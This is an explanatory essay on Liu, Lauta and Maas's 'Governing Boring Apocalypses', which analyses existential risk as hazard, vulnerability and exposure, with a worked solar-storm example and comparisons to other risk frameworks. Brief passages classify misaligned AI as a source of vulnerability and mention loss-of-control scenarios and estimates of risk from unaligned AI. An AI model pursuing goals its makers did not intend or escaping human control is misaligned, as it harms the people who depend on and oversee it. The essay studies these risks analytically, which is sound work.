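# "Governing Boring Apocalypses": Liu, Lauta and Maas on vulnerability and exposure in existential risk

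## The paper and its three terms: hazard, vulnerability and exposure

*Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018) is a paper about existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Cedervall Lauta and Matthijs Maas, scholars of law and disasters, wrote it while working at the University of Copenhagen. They argue that researchers have concentrated on the things that could destroy humanity, such as supervolcanoes, nuclear war and pandemics, and have neglected the weaknesses that determine whether humanity would survive them. They use "boring apocalypse" to mean an end that comes through slow, mundane or interacting failures, without a spectacular cause. To account for such an end, they borrow three terms from the study of natural disasters (hazard, vulnerability and exposure) and treat existential risk as the product of all three.

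The paper began as a talk at the first Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk, which the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk held in 2016. It appeared online in April 2018 and in print that September, in a special issue of the journal *Futures* edited by Adrian Currie (volume 102, pages 6–19). SJ Beard and Tom Hobson reprinted it in 2024 as chapter 4 of *An Anthology of Global Risk*. They describe its approach as "now widely adopted" in their introductory note, and several other chapters of the anthology use it.

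### Bostrom's grid and the complaint against it

The field's usual definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (2002) calls a risk existential if its "adverse outcome" would annihilate the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This includes outcomes in which people survive but can never rebuild. A review, *Extinction of the human species* (2025), still relies on Bostrom's definition. Global catastrophic risk is a looser term for a risk of serious harm on a world scale, which may stop short of extinction or permanent collapse.

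Bostrom placed existential risks on a grid of scope, the size of the population at risk, and severity, how badly that population would suffer. The 2002 version had six boxes, ranging from personal and endurable, such as a stolen car, to global and terminal, marked X. Liu, Lauta and Maas reproduce the larger version from Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Its scope runs from personal, through local, global and trans-generational, to pan-generational, which means all or almost all future generations. Severity runs from imperceptible through endurable to crushing, which means death or a permanent and drastic fall in the quality of life. Losing one hair is personal and imperceptible, a genocide is local and crushing, and X marks whatever is both pan-generational and crushing. Bostrom leaves a third variable, probability, off the grid.

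Bostrom's grid puts an asteroid and a nuclear war in the same box, marked X, because they would have the same outcome. Liu and colleagues object that the grid offers "little guidance" for telling such risks apart by source, character or complexity. Anyone trying to prevent them needs that information. Liu and colleagues concede in a note that Bostrom only wanted to separate existential risks from the far more numerous lesser misfortunes. Their main objection is to later research, which looked for single events big enough to produce the outcome directly and within a fairly short time. As an example they cite *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a leading reference work in the field, which they describe as organised as a collection of existential hazards.

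Liu, Lauta and Maas accept Bostrom's "adverse outcome" as a description of what humanity should avoid, but "take more issue with the limited range of pathways" towards it that researchers have explored. They don't think the field is wrong to study existential hazards, their term for hazards large enough to bring about the adverse outcome by themselves. Such a hazard is sufficient to end humanity, but they argue that it isn't necessary, because much smaller shocks could have the same result if society were weak enough.

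The complaint is only partly fair to Bostrom. The 2002 paper also sorts existential risks into bangs (sudden extinction), crunches (human life goes on but its development is permanently thwarted), shrieks (humanity's successors achieve only a narrow and undesirable future) and whimpers (a later civilisation gradually loses everything of value). A whimper is slow by definition. Bostrom also remarks that modern travel, the food trade and city life make a global pandemic more likely, which is in effect a point about exposure. But the four categories describe outcomes, and Bostrom assesses each cause on its own. He leaves solar flares, supervolcanoes and loss of biodiversity off the list of bangs because each seemed too unlikely to cause a global terminal disaster. Assessing causes separately leaves out what a supervolcano would do to a world already short of food.

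### Three terms from disaster studies

Liu and colleagues define a hazard as the external source of peril, such as an eruption or a pathogen. Vulnerability means "propensities or weaknesses inherent within human social, political, economic or legal systems" that make humanity more likely to succumb under pressure. In their words, "a hazard is what kills us, and a vulnerability is how we die". By exposure they mean the "reaction surface" between the two, that is, the number, scope and nature of the points where a hazard meets a vulnerability. They divide vulnerability and exposure into four categories each, according to how far human action or inaction contributes to them.

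Liu, Lauta and Maas use the example of an earthquake. An earthquake, however strong, becomes a risk only if buildings, communities or institutions could fail in shaking of that strength (vulnerability) and are in an earthquake zone (exposure). Building codes can reduce vulnerability, and decisions about where to build can reduce exposure.

None of this was new in 2018, and Liu, Lauta and Maas credit it to disaster studies. One of the works they cite is *At Risk* (2003), in which Ben Wisner, Piers Blaikie, Terry Cannon and Ian Davis argue that disasters are products of social, political and economic conditions as well as of nature. When an earthquake struck Guatemala in 1976, slum dwellers in the capital and Mayan Indians in poor towns and hamlets died at the highest rates. Middle-class homes were better protected and stood on safer ground, and a journalist called the event a "class-quake".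 Wisner and colleagues also report Red Cross figures on 2,557 disasters with natural triggers between 1991 and 2000. The average disaster killed 1,052 people in countries with low human development, 145 in the middle group and 23 in countries with high human development. The comparison is crude, since the hazards and the number of people exposed to them also differ between the groups, but worse weather and stronger earthquakes can't easily explain a gap of about 45 to 1.

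Applying the idea of vulnerability to the whole species rather than a city changes it in ways that Liu and colleagues do not dwell on. Wisner and colleagues reserve the word "vulnerable" for people, and use it mainly to compare them, such as rich and poor people on the same hillside. Humanity as a whole has no comparison group. In disaster studies, a disaster is damage so severe that recovery is unlikely without external aid, but if the damage is worldwide, there is nobody outside it to send aid. Evidence from thousands of floods, storms and earthquakes supports the claim that social conditions shape the death toll of local disasters, but there is no record of human extinctions to test whether the claim holds for the whole species.

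### What the formula means

Liu and colleagues join the three terms in a formula:

Existential Risk = Hazard × Vulnerability × Exposure

Disaster researchers had used a shorter formula. In a passage of their book reprinted as *Introduction to Vulnerability and Risk*, Wisner and colleagues write R = H × V and call it a "pseudo-equation". Their vulnerability term includes exposure, because they count only the vulnerable people who are present where and when the hazard occurs.

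Because the three factors are multiplied, the product is zero if any one of them is zero. Harm therefore requires both a hazard and a weakness that it meets, though Wisner and colleagues add that a vulnerability of nil is only theoretical. Reducing any one factor also reduces the product in proportion. Suppose one could score each factor from 0 to 1, and a volcanic eruption scored 0.8 for hazard, 0.5 for vulnerability and 0.5 for exposure. The product is 0.2. No government can make the eruption smaller, but one that halves vulnerability, perhaps by storing food, lowers the product to 0.1, as much as halving the hazard would. The effect of reducing one factor also depends on the size of the others. With exposure still at 0.5, cutting vulnerability by 0.1 lowers the product by 0.04 when the hazard is 0.8, but by only 0.01 when the hazard is 0.2.

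These scores are invented, and nobody knows how to replace them with real ones. The authors' own note warns that the formula is "not a mathematically valid equation" and only expresses how several variables are related. They leave it there, but the reasons are not hard to supply:

- The factors have no units. "Hazard" might mean how likely an event is, how strong it is, or both, and the "nature" of an interface is not a quantity at all.
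- The factors are not independent. By definition exposure is the meeting of the other two, so a city that strengthens its buildings reduces its vulnerability and also the number of points at which an earthquake can find a weakness. The product then counts one improvement twice.
- A single product covers a single hazard. Bringing exposure to asteroids down to zero would remove the risk from asteroids and leave every other risk where it was.

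So the formula is mostly a checklist, with a little logic. It supports the advice to look for remedies under all three headings, but not the claim that one remedy is worth twice another, or that vulnerability contributes more to existential risk than hazards do.

Liu and colleagues make an exception for a few hazards so large that vulnerability and exposure hardly matter. One is a physics experiment that goes wrong. Bostrom describes the speculation that a particle accelerator might disturb the vacuum of space, if that vacuum is only metastable, and make it collapse into a lower-energy state. In this process, called vacuum decay, a bubble of destruction would spread at the speed of light and tear all matter apart. Bostrom adds that current physical theories seem to rule this out. Another is the end of a simulation, on the hypothesis that humans live inside a computer program that someone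 could switch off. In such cases everyone is exposed and no institution could be built to withstand the event, so vulnerability and exposure are both at their maximum. The risk then equals the hazard, and can be reduced only by managing the hazard.

Disaster studies has a local counterpart in the 1986 Lake Nyos disaster in Cameroon, when a cloud of carbon dioxide rose from the lake and killed 1,700 people in the surrounding villages as they slept, rich and poor alike. Wisner and colleagues place it at the natural end of the spectrum and regard such cases as rare. It is much harder to say how rare they are among threats to the whole species. The more hazards there are that no society could withstand, the less there is to gain from studying anything besides the hazards themselves.

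### Other ways to divide a risk

Two months before the paper came out online, the same journal published a different scheme for analysing such risks, *Classifying global catastrophic risks* by Avin, Wintle and colleagues. It splits each scenario into a critical system that breaks down, a mechanism that spreads the failure around the world, and a failure to prevent or mitigate either. In the case of an asteroid, humanity lacks the technology to deflect it (the failure of mitigation), the impact raises dust that travels around the globe (the spread), and the dust blocks sunlight long enough to ruin the food supply (the critical system). Liu and colleagues call the scheme elegant and decline to compare it with their own.

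Unlike Avin and colleagues, Liu, Lauta and Maas have no separate term for spread. Their term "exposure" can cover the way a regional crop failure grows into a global catastrophe, but it also covers living in an earthquake zone. Avin and colleagues' division also has a practical use. Asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and nuclear wars all threaten to cut off sunlight, so ways of producing food without it would help against all three. They add that this alone does not make such food a priority, since probability, effectiveness and cost also count. But the scheme is laborious. They mapped eight scenarios against systems and spread mechanisms but did not tabulate the failures of prevention, which split every scenario into many. For example, a pandemic that begins because governments neglected veterinary surveillance needs a separate entry from one that begins with a laboratory escape.

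Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, use the same three factors as Liu, Lauta and Maas and explain more explicitly how to read them. Hazard means severity and prevalence. They multiply the three factors, but the multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction". Each product describes one hazard, so an overall figure would be the sum of the products, each weighted by the probability of its hazard. In their example of a car crash, driving slower reduces the hazard, choosing safer roads reduces exposure, and wearing a seatbelt reduces vulnerability. They then extend the equation by dividing the product by "ability to cope", meaning the ability to deal with an accident or recover from it.

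Recovery deserves its own term in the equation, since being able to rebuild quickly is different from being hard to damage. But the extended equation fails in the extreme case. Hendrycks and Mazeika reason that an existential catastrophe is permanent, so the ability to cope with it is zero and the risk is infinite. Dividing by zero actually leaves the risk undefined. If we do treat it as infinite, every existential risk becomes equally large, and reducing hazard, exposure or vulnerability makes no difference unless one of them reaches zero. The new term is more useful while a catastrophe is still unfolding and people can still recover from each setback.

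The ability to cope can only lower a risk, but what people actually do may raise it. *Climate Endgame* (2022), a research agenda by Kemp, Xu and colleagues on the worst outcomes of climate change, therefore adds response to hazard, exposure and vulnerability as a fourth determinant of risk. For example, injecting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere in response to warming might improve the most likely outcome but worsen the extreme ones, because any interruption of the programme would bring abrupt and rapid warming. In the three-term scheme, this danger would have to count as a new hazard or a new vulnerability, which would obscure its origin in an attempt to help.

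Kemp and colleagues also disagree with Liu, Lauta and Maas about how to define the outcome. They find the usual definition of existential risk "deeply ambiguous", because it depends on what one thinks humanity's potential is. They prefer thresholds such as the loss of a quarter of the world's population together with severe disruption of critical systems like food. They also give an example that no single multiplication can represent. A cyclone destroys a region's electrical infrastructure, which leaves people more vulnerable to a deadly heatwave that arrives while they have no power.

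## The two taxonomies: kinds of vulnerability and kinds of exposure

Liu and colleagues sort vulnerability and exposure into four categories, ranging from conditions that come with being human to conditions that people maintain on purpose. The table shows the categories with some of the paper's examples.

| Category | Vulnerability | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological (by existing) | Need for food, water, air and light; ageing | Supervolcanoes; events in outer space; hostile aliens |
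| Passive vulnerability (by omission); indirect exposure | Built: no asteroid defence. Institutional: little public money for refuges or emergency foods. Cultural: ridicule of disaster scenarios | Society: nuclear power, synthetic biology. Nature: extreme climate change, overfishing |
| Active vulnerability (by negligence); direct exposure | Built: flaws in common computer chips. Institutional: incentives that block cooperation. Cultural: distrust of authorities | Society: war, messages to aliens. Nature: deforestation, agriculture |
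| Intentional | Launch-on-warning nuclear forces; software flaws that intelligence services keep secret | Nuclear and biological weapons held for deterrence |

### Vulnerability: omission, negligence and intention

Ontological vulnerabilities come with having a human body in this universe. People need an almost constant supply of food and energy, so a global winter threatens them more than it does hardier species such as tardigrades. Liu and colleagues think people can do little about these weaknesses. They use this category only for vulnerabilities that the other categories don't cover, and want to keep it small.

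The other three categories correspond to ideas in law. An omission is a failure to act. Negligence is action without the care needed to prevent foreseeable harm, and intention is action meant to bring about a consequence. Liu and colleagues class the lack of an asteroid defence as an omission, because they think the technology exists and nobody has deployed it. Spectre and Meltdown, two security flaws in the design of Intel chips, fall under negligence. Manufacturers put the same chips into computers all over the world, so the flaws became a weakness almost everywhere.

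Liu and colleagues divide both passive and active vulnerabilities into built, institutional and cultural ones. Built vulnerabilities lie in physical systems or their absence. Institutional vulnerabilities are failures of direction and coordination from the top, while cultural vulnerabilities arise from below, through social habits and beliefs. They count uniform staple crops as both a built and a cultural vulnerability: built because competition pushes farmers everywhere towards the same few crops, which one engineered disease could then destroy, and cultural because globalised diets create a demand that only such monocultures can meet.

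Later research gives some support to the choice of examples. Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide?*, reviewed 152 documents on what makes regions resilient to global catastrophes. Trust in government and in other people, along with low corruption, were key predictors of how countries fared early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Food systems researchers also regularly mention genetic diversity in crops as a source of resilience. But Jehn and colleagues recorded a factor if a single document linked it to resilience, whether the link was empirical, modelled or theoretical, so the review is a better guide to what researchers believe than to how much each factor matters.

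Launch-on-warning is the paper's main example of an intended vulnerability. The United States centralises the authority to launch nuclear weapons and has a doctrine of firing on warning of an attack, but its warning systems can be wrong, and this combination creates a risk of accidental nuclear war. Liu and colleagues think this is arguably by design, citing the theorist Kenneth Boulding's argument that nuclear weapons with no chance of going off would not deter anybody. If Boulding is right, some danger is part of the purpose; if not, governments knowingly accept the risk of an accident for the sake of readiness.

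### Exposure: New Orleans and other choices

Direct and indirect exposures both come from arrangements people made for some other purpose. Direct exposure follows from the human activity itself, while indirect exposure arises from more complex interactions with other systems. Sending messages to possible alien civilisations, for instance, creates direct exposure, since one private group could endanger everyone if the aliens proved hostile. Liu and colleagues also separate exposure of society from exposure of nature, according to what is immediately at risk. Overfishing, for example, may not affect most people for years, but it wears down the natural systems they depend on.

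The distinction between indirect and direct is hard to apply. Liu and colleagues list overfishing as indirect and deforestation as direct without explaining the difference, and elsewhere they discuss the two together as activities that could curtail human development in the long run.

Liu and colleagues' example of intentional exposure is New Orleans, which lies on the Mississippi between the Gulf of Mexico and Lake Pontchartrain. After Hurricane Katrina flooded the city in 2005, some people argued for abandoning it. The US government instead gave residents incentives to return and spent billions on rebuilding, although it knew the city would remain unsafe even with better defences. Liu and colleagues don't condemn the decision. People also stay in earthquake zones such as Tehran and San Francisco for legitimate reasons of culture, history, identity or economy. They argue that when societies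 weigh survival against other things, they often choose the latter.

New Orleans doesn't quite fit the paper's definition of intentional exposure, though. The table of exposures limits the category to arrangements "intended precisely for that purpose", and nobody rebuilt New Orleans in order to expose it to floods. In the text, Liu and colleagues widen the category to exposures that exist "knowingly or recklessly". The wider definition is more useful, but it also covers many exposures in the other categories, because governments know about them and accept them for the sake of something else.

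### A solar storm and a centralised power grid

Liu and colleagues give national electricity grids as an example of active built vulnerability, because centralised and uniform grids leave society vulnerable to solar flares. They mention this only in passing, but researchers have since studied solar storms in enough detail to apply the example to every category.

The hazard begins when the Sun throws out a mass of plasma and magnetic field. If it reaches Earth, it disturbs the planet's magnetic field, and the changing field induces electric fields in the ground. These drive nearly direct currents along transmission lines and into transformers designed for alternating current. Their magnetic cores saturate, and the transformers overheat. In 1989 a storm set off the protective systems of the Hydro-Québec network and caused a large blackout.

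*Major Space Weather Risks Identified via Coupled Physics-Engineering-Economic Modeling* (Oughton, Bor and colleagues, 2024) models the US grid with separate parts for hazard, exposure and vulnerability. The hazard part estimates the electric field in the ground during storms of a given severity. The exposure part maps that field onto 10,464 substations and 16,256 transmission lines and calculates the current that reaches each transformer. The vulnerability part estimates the probability that a transformer of a certain age and design will fail at that current. So the three terms can be quantified for one hazard and one well-described system.

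According to Eos, the American Geophysical Union's news magazine, the published version of the study (2026) predicts that a once-in-250-years storm would cut off power to as many as 5 million Americans and more than 135,000 businesses, at a cost of $1.81 billion a day. In their draft, Oughton and colleagues call their estimates lower bounds because they count only overheated transformers and leave out cascading failures and the cost of restoring power. Even so, such an outage would be a national emergency, far short of an existential catastrophe. Jehn and colleagues report that researchers still disagree about the danger, with estimates ranging from a manageable disruption to the loss of 10–15% of the global economy.

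The ontological part of the vulnerability is small. People have always needed water and food, but only for about a century have they relied on electricity to pump the one and refrigerate the other. The passive boxes are easier to fill:

- **Built:** Many grids lack devices to block the ground currents, and civilians mostly lack the backup radio networks that some militaries probably have.
- **Institutional:** The United States held its first full space-weather exercise on 8–9 May 2024, according to NOAA's *Nation's First Space Weather Simulation Exercise Examines U.S. Preparedness* (2025). Slides on the results from the National Academies (2025) call for clearer roles and for a response plan that identifies who makes the final decisions.
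- **Cultural:** The same slides call for a national education campaign, which suggests that the public knows little about the danger.

The active vulnerabilities in the built category include the centralised grid and some side effects of good policy. For example, grids that rely more on renewable energy have fewer heavy spinning turbines, whose inertia helps keep a grid stable. An active cultural vulnerability might be the habit of relying on digital services for everything.

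The active institutional box is more contentious. US rules require grid owners to test their systems against a "benchmark" storm, so the value of the test depends on the choice of benchmark. Research reported by the UAF Geophysical Institute in Alaska suggests that scientists may underestimate how strongly Earth's magnetic field responds to intense storms. NERC, which writes reliability standards for the North American grid, nevertheless considers the current standards sufficient. According to the trade publication RTO Insider's *TPL-007* page, NERC asked the federal regulator to deny a request for mandatory studies of solar storms and electromagnetic pulses. Liu and colleagues list overconfidence in foreseeing risks as an active institutional vulnerability, but whether NERC is overconfident depends on how severe the storms can get.

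The box for intended vulnerability is empty, because nobody keeps a grid weak so that a solar storm can damage it. A secret software flaw would make the grid easier to hack but no more vulnerable to a solar storm.

The ontological exposure is living on a planet near an active star. Exposure also depends on where people build. The USGS, the US government's geological survey, found that the eastern and midwestern states, which contain many of the country's largest cities, are the most affected regions because of the bedrock beneath them. Long transmission lines across such ground are a direct exposure of society. Supply chains are an indirect exposure. In an earlier study by Oughton and colleagues, direct losses inside the blackout zone averaged only 49% of the total cost. The category for exposure of nature is almost empty, unless a long blackout drives people to cut down forests for fuel.

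Links between national power grids could count as exposure that governments knowingly keep. The links let European countries support one another in a disruption, but Jehn and colleagues cite the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal as a sign that they can also be a weakness. A government that keeps them for their benefits makes the same kind of choice as the government that rebuilt New Orleans.

### Where the boxes overlap

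Shared infrastructure is hard to classify under this scheme. Liu and colleagues list uniform grids and chips as vulnerabilities, but in their text they say that the internet and energy markets might count as exposures, because these create new points of contact between hazards and weaknesses. We could resolve this by classifying a system's properties separately, so that the grid can appear under both headings without contradiction. In the solar-storm model, for example, the length and route of a transmission line affect how much current reaches a transformer (exposure), and the transformer's age and design affect whether it fails (vulnerability).

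This doesn't work as well for AI. Liu and colleagues list "misaligned" AI as an intended vulnerability and AI in general as an indirect exposure, and they also name AI among the technologies that pose existential hazards. A misaligned system has different goals from the ones its makers wanted, so they can hardly have intended the misalignment. Negligence would fit better. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) has a cleaner division, in which the vulnerability is a state of society and the catalyst for disaster lies in the AI system.

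Part of the difficulty is that Liu and colleagues define a hazard as external. In a chemical plant, another of Hendrycks and Mazeika's examples, the three factors are easy to tell apart because the chemicals are separate from the people they might harm. When the system at risk is all of human society, anything people make is already inside it. In a note, Liu and colleagues classify dangerous physics experiments as an exposure because people actively decide to run them. By that reasoning, nuclear war would also be an exposure, and only natural events would remain hazards.

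Liu, Lauta and Maas call the line between active and passive institutional vulnerability "admittedly thin" and suggest recklessness as the distinguishing feature. They class failure to coordinate against a known risk, such as climate change, as active, and unwillingness to find out about unknown risks as passive. But they also list the lack of an asteroid defence as passive, even though asteroids are a known risk. The legal terms add to the confusion because they don't form a single scale. Omission describes conduct, whereas negligence and intention describe fault. A lifeguard who lets a swimmer drown has omitted to act, and may have done so carelessly or on purpose.

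These overlaps do little harm if the taxonomies serve as a checklist. Someone who lists the power grid under two categories may think of two repairs, rerouting lines and replacing transformers. But the overlaps rule out more ambitious uses, such as counting a country's vulnerabilities or comparing it with another country, since the totals would depend on who did the sorting. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) proposes describing each AI risk along several dimensions and mapping its causal pathways separately. Liu and colleagues' categories could be reworked in the same way, with action or inaction as one dimension and carelessness or purpose as another.

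### What law and adaptation can do

The overlaps matter more when a category is supposed to point to a remedy. Liu and colleagues argue that law and policy can do more as vulnerabilities move from ontological towards intentional, since legislation can't change the laws of physics. They don't match legal tools to categories, but some matches are fairly natural. Lawmakers can answer an omission with a duty to act, negligence with standards of care and liability, and intention with a prohibition or a treaty. Classing misaligned AI as intentional would then suggest a ban on creating it deliberately, which hardly anyone wants to do.

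Intentional vulnerabilities are also probably not the easiest to change. A government could decide to change its launch doctrine, but it has the doctrine because it believes it deters enemies. People usually defend what they maintain on purpose. Liu and colleagues seem to recognise this. They write that setting the ontological and intentional categories apart lets limited resources go to "the most tractable areas", which implies that those areas are the passive and active categories in between.

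The US rules on solar storms are a good example of law at work there. According to a 2018 rule from FERC, the federal energy regulator, the first version of the standard required grid operators to assess their systems against the benchmark storm and to develop a corrective action plan if they fell short. The standard can't prevent solar storms, but it makes failing to prepare for them a breach of duty. NERC's board adopted a fourth version in February 2020.

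Liu and colleagues call this adaptation, which makes society better able to withstand a hazard, as opposed to mitigation, which averts or reduces the hazard. They think existential-risk research undervalues adaptation because it equates the risk with the hazard. If the hazard is an apocalypse by definition, preparing to withstand it makes no sense. Once vulnerability counts as part of the risk, it makes sense to adapt before a catastrophe, and not only among the survivors afterwards. The field had not ignored adaptation entirely. *Managing and mitigating future public health risks* points out that Maher and Baum's classification of catastrophes includes the possibility of adapting to them.

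Adaptation is appealing for solar storms because mitigation is impossible. Microsoft Research's *Forecasting space weather risks on power grids* (2026) describes a machine-learning system that predicts where damage is likely 30 to 60 minutes before a storm arrives. With enough warning, operators could switch a grid off until the storm passes, which Jehn and colleagues note would make damage much less likely. But the warning is of little use if nobody knows who may order a blackout, so the forecast's usefulness depends on fixing the institutional gap that the 2024 exercise exposed.

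Liu and colleagues suggest that adaptation may be preferable to mitigation, both because structural vulnerabilities are so complex and because adaptation can now take place at the same time as mitigation. The second reason supports doing both, rather than preferring either. They also warn that attempts to reduce vulnerability may create new risks, and the work on regional resilience supports this. An older grid that workers can run by hand withstands a cyberattack better, but a large modern industrial base makes it easier to replace lost goods. Local renewable grids help when national infrastructure fails, but wind and solar power both decline if soot or volcanic ash blocks sunlight. A government that wants to adapt therefore still has to decide which hazards to adapt to.

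## The argument that mundane failures can end in catastrophe

Liu and colleagues build their argument for studying vulnerability and exposure across several parts of the paper. It amounts to five premises:

1. What matters is whether humanity reaches the adverse outcome, whichever path leads there.
2. An existential hazard is sufficient for that outcome but not necessary.
3. A small shock can tip a fragile, exposed system into collapse.
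4. Past civilisations fell in this way.
5. The world's civilisations have since merged, so the next collapse could be global.

Liu, Lauta and Maas conclude that working only on existential hazards may do little to lower the total probability of the adverse outcome, because other paths could lead to it "with a potentially higher probability".

Hardly anyone would dispute that the outcome matters more than the path, or that more than one path could lead to it. But a possible path needn't be a likely one, so the argument depends mostly on its claims about small shocks and past collapses. For these, Liu and colleagues rely on three writers of broad histories. Jared Diamond describes collapse as a slow, protracted process that emerges from complex interactions. Ronald Wright thinks civilisations often fall suddenly, because a society that already takes everything its environment can supply has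 no margin left for ordinary natural fluctuations. Niall Ferguson compares a civilisation to a termite mound, with very many interacting parts, which can look stable for a long time until a slight disturbance brings it down. Liu and colleagues sum up the record by saying that "historically civilisational collapses are boring".

However, Diamond describes slow declines and Ferguson describes sudden ones. The difference matters to anyone hoping to intervene, because a slow decline leaves time to respond. The two accounts are compatible if weaknesses build up slowly and then cause a sudden collapse. Liu and colleagues probably have this in mind, in which case "boring" describes only the build-up.

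### Moving the word "existential"

In the spectacular cases that the field usually studies, the word "existential" belongs to the hazard. Liu and colleagues propose moving it to either of the other two terms:

Existential Risk = Hazard × Existential Vulnerability × Exposure

Existential Risk = Hazard × Vulnerability × Existential Exposure

The hazard can be minor. A crop disease that would normally ruin one region's harvest might cause famine worldwide if the world grew only a few varieties, which would be an existential vulnerability. A local fault might do the same kind of damage if every country depended on the faulty system, which would be an existential exposure.

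Liu and colleagues hold that a vulnerability can't, by definition, turn into a catastrophe without outside input, but they allow the input to be many events too small for anyone to notice. This condition is easy to meet, since bad harvests, equipment faults and local disputes happen all the time. But if small shocks are so common and humanity is still here, then either no existential vulnerability has existed so far or the right shock hasn't yet occurred. Choosing between these explanations would require some idea of how likely a small shock is to end in irreversible collapse.

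### What the conclusion depends on

The paper offers no such estimate, but the risk over a century depends heavily on it. Suppose, for illustration, that the world suffers twenty small shocks a century, and each has an independent 1% chance of causing irreversible collapse. The chance of getting through all twenty is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, which leaves an 18% chance of collapse. If the chance per shock is instead 1 in 100,000, the chance of collapse over the century is about 0.02%.

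The example also includes spectacular hazards with a 5% chance of ending humanity in the same century, a figure that is also invented. It assumes that researchers find a way to eliminate these hazards completely.

| Chance of collapse per small shock (invented) | Total risk with spectacular hazards | Total risk without them |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22.3% | 18.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5.02% | 0.02% |

If each mundane shock has a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe, eliminating every spectacular hazard removes less than a fifth of the total risk, and Liu and colleagues are right that the field focuses mostly on the smaller part of it. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, eliminating those hazards removes more than 99% of the risk. All five premises could be true in both cases, so they don't establish the conclusion without an estimate of that chance.

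We can't get the number from history either. Even at 1% per shock, the world would have an 82% chance of surviving one century and a 67% chance of surviving two. A closely connected world economy is hardly older than two centuries, so we'd expect it to have survived so far whether the risk is 1% or lower. The assumption that shocks are independent is also doubtful, since one shock may weaken society before the next, or people may learn from it and prepare.

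### Past collapses and survivors

The collapses that Diamond, Wright and Ferguson write about were local, so people survived them and other societies carried on elsewhere. The record supports the claim that modest shocks can bring down a fragile society, but it contains no example of a collapse that ended humanity or permanently stopped its development.

Humanity has recovered from some much larger shocks. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the UN's disaster agency and the International Science Council, list the few events that might count as global catastrophes. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed up to 100 million people, about 5.4% of the world's population. The Black Death probably killed more than 10%, which researchers often use as the threshold for a global catastrophe. But most people in the fourteenth century lived close to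 where their food grew and didn't need electricity, so their recovery is weak evidence that we would recover too.

This is why the claim about merged civilisations matters so much to the argument. When one society fell in the past, its failure didn't have to reach the others, and now it might. This is plausible, but connections also protect people. A country whose harvest fails can buy food abroad, as long as the exporters' harvests haven't failed too. Trade therefore makes small local shocks less dangerous and very large ones more dangerous, which is nearly the opposite of what an argument about small shocks requires. To defend the argument, one would have to show that small shocks can grow large before trade and aid absorb them.

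The merger also hasn't left everyone equally exposed. Jehn and colleagues' study of regional resilience found no place that would withstand every kind of global catastrophe, but isolated places and those that produce their own food do better against many of them. Australia was resilient across the widest range of scenarios, though it would still need continued trade and international cooperation. These differences make it hard to see how a cascade of ordinary failures would kill everybody. *Extinction of the human species* finds it unclear whether even nuclear war, pandemics or environmental degradation could plausibly do that.

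Liu and colleagues don't need to show that mundane failures could cause extinction, because Bostrom's definition of existential risk also covers a permanent loss of humanity's potential. A collapse would qualify if survivors could never rebuild. Past collapses are weak evidence of whether they could, because earlier survivors had neighbours to learn from and had never depended on industrial technology.

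### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), give a more exact account of what a shock would have to do. They describe three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience allows humanity to survive and recover from a global catastrophe. For any given risk, the probability of extinction is

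p = c × g × e

where c is the probability that the risk causes a catastrophe, g the probability that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e the probability that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. Unlike the terms in Liu and colleagues' formula, these are conditional probabilities, so multiplying them is legitimate.

The layers help explain the invented figures above. A small shock is already past prevention. If one shock in ten became global and one global catastrophe in ten were irreversible, the chance per shock would be 1 in 100. If the figures were one in a hundred and one in a thousand, it would be 1 in 100,000. Neither pair is obviously absurd, at least to someone who hasn't studied a particular shock in detail.

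Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give reasons to expect the lower figures. A catastrophe that grows step by step, as an epidemic does, usually gives people several chances to stop it. A catastrophe can also cause extinction only by killing everyone or preventing the survivors' long-term recovery. People live all over the planet, and some are cut off from outside contact for months or have several years' worth of stored food.

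But their account may also contain the best argument for taking mundane failures seriously. A growing catastrophe is harder to stop if it makes cooperation difficult, doesn't look like a danger, or unfolds so slowly that people leave it to later generations. Mundane failures often have all of these features. A gradual loss of trust in public authorities, for example, is unlikely to prompt an emergency summit. At the last layer, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe "capability risks", in which society permanently loses an ability it needs to survive. These might take hundreds or thousands of years to lead to extinction. In one of their examples, a conventional war escalates into a nuclear one, civilisation never recovers, and the survivors are killed by a later catastrophe that an advanced society could easily have avoided.

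They also discuss risk factors, which are events or conditions that weaken the defences against many risks at once. In their example, a terrorist attack on one airport caused planes to divert to another, which became so crowded that planes could no longer use separate routes for taxiing and take-off. Two collided on the runway, in the deadliest accident in aviation history. The attack would not have led to the collision if the second airport had been emptier, and on most days the crowding would only have been a nuisance. Growing specialisation and global interdependence could weaken humanity's resilience in a similar way, without any conspicuous event.

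Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say their classification contributes to Liu and colleagues' goal of looking beyond hazards. They recommend that anyone with a large enough budget spend substantially on all three layers, because each has diminishing returns. But they call it an open question whether reducing particular risks or underlying risk factors does more good. Their calculation also omits interactions between different risks, which would be the source of a boring apocalypse.

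### Ord and the point of no return

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, takes a more hazard-centred approach in *The Precipice* (2020), estimating the probability that each of several causes will lead to an existential catastrophe within a century. Sundaram and Mani report that his estimates include about 1 in 10 for unaligned artificial intelligence and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, with a total of about 1 in 6.

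Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This suggests a decisive event after which humanity can no longer recover. On this view, a weak institution or a uniform food supply is at most an existential risk factor, Ord's term for a condition that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe.

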